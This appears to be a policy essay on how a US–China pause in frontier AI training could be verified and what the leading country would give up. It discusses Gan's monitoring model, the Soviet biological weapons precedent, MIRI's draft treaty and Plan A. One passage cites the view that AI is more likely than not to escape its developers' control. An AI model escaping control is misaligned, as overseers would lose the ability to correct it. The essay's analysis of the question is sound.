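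A hardwired pause could also lengthen the time a complying country needs to restart training. In an ordinary pause, American companies could switch their chips from inference back to training fairly soon. After several years of a hardwired pause, they might have to wait for factories to make training chips again. A cheater would face the same shortage, except for any old chips it had hidden, which would become more valuable as everyone else gave theirs up. Chips missed in the initial census could therefore matter more in the fifth year of the pause than in the first.

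Holliday told Nautilus that the group studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can be confident that the other is pausing too. China could not easily build the necessary chips alone. Fithian says it can make the second-best type of chip-printing machine but still has to buy components abroad. He thinks that a superpower that openly refused to pause could be slowed a lot, but that stopping it would be much harder than reaching an agreement. The proposal therefore addresses the fear that China would cheat, but only partly addresses the fear that it would refuse to pause.

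### The Biological Weapons Convention

An earlier ban shows how long cheating can last when a treaty has no inspectors. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the weapons entirely but gave nobody the job of checking compliance. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

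The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, using a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause within about a year but could not prove it. The most important evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the laboratories, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

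The objector can fairly cite this as proof that a great power may sign a ban and break it on a huge scale. It also shows the limits of relying on whistleblowers. Pasechnik's information was invaluable, but he defected only after 14 years, and a country pausing AI development might have less than a year to discover cheating and respond.

The United States could tolerate such a long delay because it had nuclear weapons and had decided it did not need biological ones. It would be in a much weaker position if it discovered in 2040 that China had been training stronger AI since 2027. But that risk would probably make both countries search much harder for an AI breakout than the United States searched for Soviet biological weapons.

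AI hardware is also easier to track than biological weapons equipment. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and many countries can supply what it needs, whereas only a few companies can make frontier AI chips. AI research is harder to track than the hardware and is closer to biology, because a small team can do important work in an ordinary building and the permitted work resembles the forbidden work.

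### How much monitoring would be enough?

To discourage a breakout, inspectors have to make cheating a worse bet than complying, but they don't have to be certain of finding it. Neither country will join, though, if monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to it. Gan combines these two requirements in his model of a leader and a follower.

The model uses the payoffs from Gan's game about pausing and racing. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. Gan assumes that the other country resumes racing if it discovers the cheating in time, so a cheater caught in time gets 1.0.

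In the formulas, w is the response window in months, and m is the intensity of monitoring, meaning the average number of times a month that it would expose a breakout. The chance of catching a cheater in time is then

1 − e^(−m × w).

More intensive monitoring raises this chance, and so does a longer window. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the cheater's average payoff is no more than 2.5. This gives the deterrence condition,

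m ≥ 0.383 / w,

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0). The top of the fraction is what a successful cheater gains compared with racing, and the bottom is what a country gains by cooperating. The more tempting it is to cheat, the more monitoring is needed.

The second condition is about whether countries will join. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a cost above that:

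27m ≤ 1.5, or m ≤ 0.0556.

Monitoring can deter a breakout and still leave cooperation worthwhile only if the response window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 / 0.0556). If the window is shorter, the burden of adequate monitoring outweighs the benefit of cooperation, and the countries go back to racing.

At the start of the pause, the window for finding secret cheating in time to respond is 12 months. This requires monitoring that produces about 0.032 findings a month, which lowers each country's payoff from cooperating by 0.86. The remaining payoff is 1.64, well above the 1.0 from a race.

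This is a surprisingly low standard for monitoring. It would take 31 months on average to find a breakout, and a cheater would have only a 32% chance of being caught in time. A government can rationally decide not to cheat at those odds, but its rival may not feel safe knowing that 68% of attempts would succeed. Deterrence also depends on the cheater having the payoffs that Gan assumes. A Chinese leader who valued control of AI more highly than Gan assumes might cheat anyway.

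A country that cares about security will want a better chance of catching a breakout. By Gan's formula, reducing a cheater's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would require about 0.19 findings a month, which is about 3.5 times the most that either country would pay for in his example. Even if the countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, about half of all breakouts would succeed. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by more than two-thirds before they could afford a 10% standard.

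Real inspections might do better than this for large training runs. Inspectors who visited every declared data centre each month would probably take less than 31 months to expose a run on 100,000 chips. The model's low detection rates seem more realistic for a secret laboratory with few chips. Gan's monitoring intensity is a single number that doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so it doesn't show which of the methods in the table would be sufficient.

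### The window closes as compute grows

The most important result in Gan's model is that the time available to respond to cheating shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both countries comply. They stop improving their AI, so the capability gap between them stays the same, but they keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the trailing country starts cheating in the second year, it therefore has more compute than it had on the first day and needs less time to close the gap.

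| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes, slightly |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

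After 18.9 months of the pause, the window falls below 6.89 months and an agreement on these terms is no longer worthwhile. A fixed deadline for inspectors can fail even earlier. If they promise to find any breakout within ten months, that is soon enough at the start, but a follower that begins cheating a year into the pause needs only 8.61 months.

How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation holds through month 31.8. Gan's example is a 36-month pause, and a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ended, so his condition no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, more than the 12 available at the start, and they never reach an agreement.

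The figures in the table assume that a complying country can restart immediately. If restarting takes one month, the last date on which cooperation is worthwhile moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it takes two, the date moves to month 10.9. Each month of delay makes that date about four months earlier, so companies have a reason to keep their training teams and equipment ready, although that equipment would also be ready for a breakout.

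Countries can make the agreement last longer by making it more valuable to both. Gan considers a version in which the follower must do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify that research too. The extra research makes a catastrophe less likely if both comply, so cheating becomes less attractive and the countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. In his illustration, cooperation then lasts through month 25.5.

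Limiting chips would address the cause of the problem more directly. If compute stopped growing, the window in Gan's model would not shrink. The hardwired pause would come close to this by ending the production of training chips, although better methods could still let a cheater do more with old ones. Inference chips might also help a cheater somewhat, by running AI systems that do research.

Plan A needs some measure like this because its pause would last five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in the example. The AI Futures Project proposes that if the deal broke down, the countries would destroy the computing capacity they had built since signing it. Each might hold a switch that could disable the other's new data centres, or they might build them abroad, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.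 These arrangements would let a country that discovered cheating stop it without having to develop AI faster than the cheater, but they would not work on data centres that nobody had found.

Inspectors may have less time to catch a cheater if countries pause at a higher level of AI capability. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the cheater would then need less progress to reach dangerous capabilities and would have better AI to help with the work. This is a drawback of the surgical pause, which waits until danger is close.

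### When the rivals are close together

Gan's main example is fairly favorable to the complying country, because the follower depends heavily on learning from the leader. The follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. The follower still catches up in 12 months, which suggests that even the small share of compute missing from Plan A's estimate could matter if a cheater could learn enough from others.

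A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement would be possible at the original price of monitoring. At half that price, the countries could start one, because the minimum window would be 3.45 months, which is shorter than the 4.4 months the follower would need.

If countries have equal capability, a cheater would be ahead on its first day of cheating. An agreement between them can still work if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation lasts through month 12.4 if a cheater needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but it never starts if six months' worth is enough.

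A common ceiling might make a pause acceptable to China, but once Chinese companies had lawfully caught up to it, both countries would have less time to respond to a breakout. Negotiators who offered China the same ceiling would therefore also need to offer, and ask for, better inspections.

How long the agreement lasts also depends on the expected outcome of a race. If the leader expected to end a race with 55% of the control rather than half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the agreement would last only through month 10.8. At 60%, it would last only through month 2.9. A large American advantage may help persuade Beijing to negotiate, as Bessent believes, but it could also make Beijing more tempted to cheat on the agreement.

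### What the model leaves out

These dates depend on one economist's illustrative numbers and are not forecasts of how long a real agreement would last. They also depend heavily on the perceived danger. With the 80% risk from Gan's longer simulation, the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, and cooperation works only from then until month 10.4. At a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little more than racing that it barely lasts beyond the first day.

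The model's account of monitoring is also too simple. It includes the resources that countries spend on inspections but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which could matter more to both governments. Including the risk to secrets would make an agreement harder to reach and might rule one out even if inspections took few resources.

In the model, every discovery of cheating is true, public and accepted by both sides, but real evidence is often none of these. The Soviet Union offered an innocent explanation for the deaths in Sverdlovsk, and China or the United States could offer one for an unusual pattern of chip use. If a government took four months to decide whether to believe its inspectors, it would have four months less to respond. A false alarm could also end a pause that both countries were keeping.

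Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Gan considers one round of decisions at a time, but countries that expected to renew an agreement for years would have more to lose by cheating. The prospect of future cooperation can deter a breakout even when monitoring is imperfect, as the hardwired pause paper also argues. The model also leaves out cheaper inspection tools that may arrive during the pause.

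The most contestable assumption is that a breakout succeeds as soon as the follower passes the level where the leader stopped. In Gan's simulation, even a leader that waits the full 36 months reaches the final milestone first, so the follower's breakout would not be decisive if only that milestone mattered. The response window matters because the follower might do something irreversible while it was temporarily ahead, such as disabling American infrastructure or AI data centres. An objector who relies on a short window therefore has to explain what China could do with a few months' lead that the United States could not prevent or later undo.

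## What the leading country gives up when everyone complies

Even if China signed a pause and inspectors confirmed that it was complying, the United States would still be worse off in some ways. In the conference version of MIRI's plan, the most detailed agreement drafted, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also list lost benefits from AI, some risk of authoritarian abuse, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets.

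The introduction has only that phrase on the subject, but the draft's articles suggest how it would happen. At first the lead would seem to survive. People could keep running models trained before the agreement, and no country would have to share its models with another. The best American models would therefore stay ahead of anything a Chinese company could legally train.

The United States would lose its means of staying ahead. According to figures from Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete the largest training run the draft allows, 10^24 operations, in two years. A thousand chips working as efficiently would need about 12 days. China has far more than a thousand, so a larger American stock of chips would no longer produce better new models. China would also gain a formal say over American AI, because any run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from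 both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Scher and colleagues accept these terms because they think racing is more dangerous. They say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments impose strict safeguards against far smaller risks, such as those in the nuclear industry. An objector who puts the risk at one in a thousand could agree about what the leading country would give up and still reject the draft.

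### What a halt freezes and what keeps changing

A halt on training mainly freezes the gap between the two countries' best models. The causes of that gap can keep changing unless the agreement limits them too, and the proposals differ a good deal in how much they limit. The table compares MIRI's draft, the simple cap on training compute that Finke assumes, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

| What could change | MIRI's draft | Finke's assumed cap | Plan A |
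|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of new models | Training cap and a ban on better methods | Training cap only, so better data and methods still help | Slows, then stops for some years |
| Chips and chipmaking | Research restricted, output may be capped, equipment sales need both countries' consent | No limit | Growth in compute capped |
| Energy supply | No limit | No limit | No direct limit |
| Researchers and methods | Some research banned, including teaching and publishing it | No limit | Frontier research continues in public |
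| Use of existing models | Allowed, with monitoring | Allowed | Allowed |

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. MIRI's draft would loosen American control over the chips but not over the tools. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, so the United States would have to abandon much of its present policy towards China, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both countries. Scher and colleagues treat the two differently because AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep supplying a country for many years after that country leaves the agreement.

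The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and chipmaking methods. This would hold back Nvidia and TSMC, which already lead. The effect on Chinese chipmakers is less clear, because negotiators could dispute whether learning to make what TSMC already makes counts as a forbidden "advancement". If it does not, China could close the gap in chipmaking during the halt.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production and accepts weaker models in the meantime. A halt of that length would suit the strategy very well, because American models would not get further ahead while China built its factories.

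None of the three proposals directly limits energy supply. The report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) counts energy production among the strengths that make China a serious competitor. The American advantage is in data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on them this year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. A halt would remove one of the main reasons for that spending, although companies would still want chips to serve customers. China would have good reason to keep building power stations, because they supply its whole economy.

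A long halt would also erode expertise. Engineers who know how to train frontier models would find other work, and under MIRI's draft nobody could legally teach the prohibited parts of that work to their successors. The United States would probably lose more because it has more of this expertise.

A halt would make stolen models more valuable. Today, stealing an American model would save a Chinese company about seven months, the time it could expect to need to catch up by itself. During a halt no better model would replace the stolen one, so a single theft could close the gap in models until the halt ended. MIRI's draft forbids members to share prohibited research, but it also commits them not to interfere with each other's intelligence gathering when it is lawful and meant for verification. The draft's definition of lawful methods includes "cyber". American security officials would surely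 want to know how to distinguish verification from spying on models.

The contest would then shift towards using the models that already exist. According to Astral Codex Ten, China is most likely to dominate in applications, because it is already better at most advanced manufacturing and its government can override worries about jobs or intellectual property. MIRI's draft would encourage some of this work, including research on robots for specific tasks. It is hard to say whether the United States' larger supply of chips for running models would matter more than China's larger number of factories in which to use those models.

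Something similar happened after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for setting limits below the current level. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not its number of cruisers, so the naval powers competed in cruisers until they agreed in 1930 to limit those too.

### Who gains from the way a pause ends

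A country that is ahead when a pause begins can use its remaining advantages only if the terms let it resume development. If either side can end the pause alone, the side with more chips and better-prepared companies will gain from ending it. If both must consent, the side that is behind can refuse until it has caught up.

Older treaties offer little guidance on when a pause should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

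Finke therefore proposes his own terms. The limits would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties still disagreed about the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He imagines the limit on training compute rising in steps, and a large enough increase would effectively end the agreement.

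A country could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, after giving four months' notice. Finke derives this figure from a particular danger. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit, and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a very large frontier data centre takes 12 months, but developers have finished one frontier facility in around four. If the members can leave within four months, they can resume before the outsider's data centre is ready. The notice period would have to be shorter if construction became faster. (Four months is already fairly short. Only 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites have shorter or similar notice periods.)

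These terms protect the leader's position quite well. The United States could withdraw with all its chips and models, and could refuse to extend the agreement if it expected to win the race that followed. China would know this when it signed. Finke also warns that companies confident of the pause's end date would spend the last part of it preparing to restart, and those with the most money and chips could prepare best.

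MIRI's draft is much harder to leave. It has no end date, and a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice. During that year, the country must hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards, the remaining members could still act against it if it worked towards superintelligence, using force if necessary. Under the agreement, either the United States or China could veto a proposal to raise the training limit.

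An American government that believed it could proceed safely would therefore need Beijing's approval. Beijing might refuse because it sincerely disagreed about the danger, or because it wanted to give its chipmakers a few more years. Washington would have the same veto if China wanted to proceed. Beijing's veto is probably the most important way the draft cedes the lead, because the United States could not regain the lead by leaving the agreement.

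The two plans differ partly because they address different risks. Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because a country outside the agreement might reach the frontier, and he would omit that right if no such country existed. Scher and colleagues fear that one withdrawal would set off a new race, so they want countries to gain no advantage by leaving.

The leader can lose some of its advantage while the limits last if it does less than they allow. The naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States. For much of the following decade, the United States did not build all the smaller warships it was entitled to, while Japan built steadily. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and when the treaty expired two years later, the American advantage was smaller than the terms had allowed.

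### Plan A's restart

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario delays superintelligence until 2040. AI progress continues more slowly until the mid-2030s, when the countries pause at systems that outperform top human experts. They restart about five years later in the scenario, but the plan doesn't guarantee either country that date. The pause could continue indefinitely if researchers still had not learned to make AI reliably share human aims.

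Under Plan A, the leading country would deliberately give up its lead. Frontier developers would publish their training methods, and companies in several countries would reach roughly the same level before the pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, sees this as a benefit because he fears one government or a few executives controlling the most capable AI.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a deal would attract China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to grant. He adds that Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. This is a serious problem for the plan, and better inspections would not solve it, because the obstacle is what the two countries want, not whether they trust each other.

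The plan partly protects the leading country if the agreement collapses. Kokotajlo expects that after years of agreement the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute, so a collapse would start a much faster race than the one the agreement had stopped. The plan proposes destroying the data centres built since signing, which would return each country to roughly its earlier computing capacity and restore the United States' old advantage in chips.

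The leading country could not regain its secrets, since nobody can unpublish a training method. Kokotajlo acknowledges that perhaps not all of the progress would be reversible. Destroying data centres would also leave any new Chinese chip factories standing. How much of the lead survived would therefore depend on its source. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier AI and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. If that is right, Plan A's insurance would restore a large part of the American position, at least until the new factories had replaced the lost chips. It would restore much less if American companies are ahead mainly because of what their researchers know.

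### How much does a speed limit cost?

Amodei argues that the leader can slow down without giving up much. In his September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He has also proposed a speed limit on self-improving AI. The Times of Israel reports that he expects the leader would lose little by slowing from very rapid to rapid progress, and that doing so could make AI much safer. He compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

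The argument is sound if both countries would otherwise speed up together. If each then advanced half as fast, the leader would reach each level of capability later, but still before the other country. The gap in capability would stay the same but take twice as long to cross, so a seven-month lead would become fourteen months.

The claim that the leader gives up little is weaker if the leader would otherwise have pulled away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-improving AI lets American companies make four years of progress in one year, measured at today's pace, while Chinese companies make one. An American lead of seven months would grow to 43 months. Under a limit of twice today's pace, it would grow to 19 months if China could not speed up, and stay at seven if China also reached the limit. The United States would give up two years of additional lead in the first case and three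 in the second. An American official who hoped to turn such a lead into lasting security would consider that a substantial loss.

Amodei compares AI to missiles. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more missiles, and he seems to think that a moderate lead in AI likewise gives a country most of the security that a huge one would. This assumes that no amount of AI would let one country disarm the other. If a large enough lead could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, the extra two or three years would matter a great deal to Washington, and would frighten Beijing for the same reason.

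He does not extend the argument to a full pause, which he ranks as harder to agree on than a speed limit. Under a speed limit, American companies would keep their engineers, their customers' interest in new models and their reasons to build data centres. A halt lasting years would put all three at risk.

### A lead in something nobody can control

Another reply is that being ahead is worth less if neither country can control what it is building. Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them. He thinks that under current conditions AI is more likely than not to escape its developers' control. On that view, the leading country would probably be the first to cause a disaster if it stayed ahead, so it gives up much less by pausing.

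Gan's game shows how much of its lead a country should be willing to give up for safety. Suppose the United States expects to end a race with 80% of the control, and Gan's other values and costs stay the same. If there were no risk of catastrophe, the United States should accept a mutual pause only if the pause left it with at least 65%. If a race carried the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues cite and a pause carried none, the minimum would fall to 55%. With Gan's own figures, a 40% risk in a race and 10% in a pause, it would fall to 28%. The minimum would be even lower for someone who cared more about survival than Gan's values imply.

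The reply assumes that a pause reduces the danger rather than merely postpones it. Amodei sees little sense in the pause people proposed in 2023, but he thinks the time would be useful now because researchers can learn so much more from today's models about how AI goes wrong. Scher and colleagues are less confident and say even five years might not be enough. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow Plan A. If the countries restarted with the problem unsolved, the United States would face much the same danger with a smaller lead to help manage it. A lead helps because, as Carl Shulman argued, a developer that is well ahead has time to stop and fix a fault.

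### A lead that a race might lose anyway

How much a country loses by giving up its lead also depends on how long that lead would have lasted. The United States could lose its lead even without a pause. *America's Superintelligence Project* concludes that foreign powers have probably already penetrated American AI projects, and that China has the talent, the energy and, for now, the chips to compete. It also warns that data centres built with today's supply chains could contain hidden Chinese sabotage, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

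If these warnings are right, objectors should not assume that America would stay ahead indefinitely without a pause. But most of the same weaknesses would remain during a pause. Chinese spies could still steal models, and China could still build power stations. The United States would be better off pausing only if it used the time to fix the weaknesses, or if the agreement limited China's gains more than a race would.

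How much the United States gives up also depends on when superintelligence arrives. If China needs ten years to catch up in chips and superintelligence is twenty years away, the American lead in compute will probably be gone before it can be decisive, and the United States would give up little by trading it for an agreement now. If superintelligence is three years away, the lead may well last long enough to be decisive. Many of the strongest supporters of a pause expect the shorter timeline, so they cannot easily tell Washington that its lead would have disappeared anyway. They have to argue that using it to race would be too dangerous.
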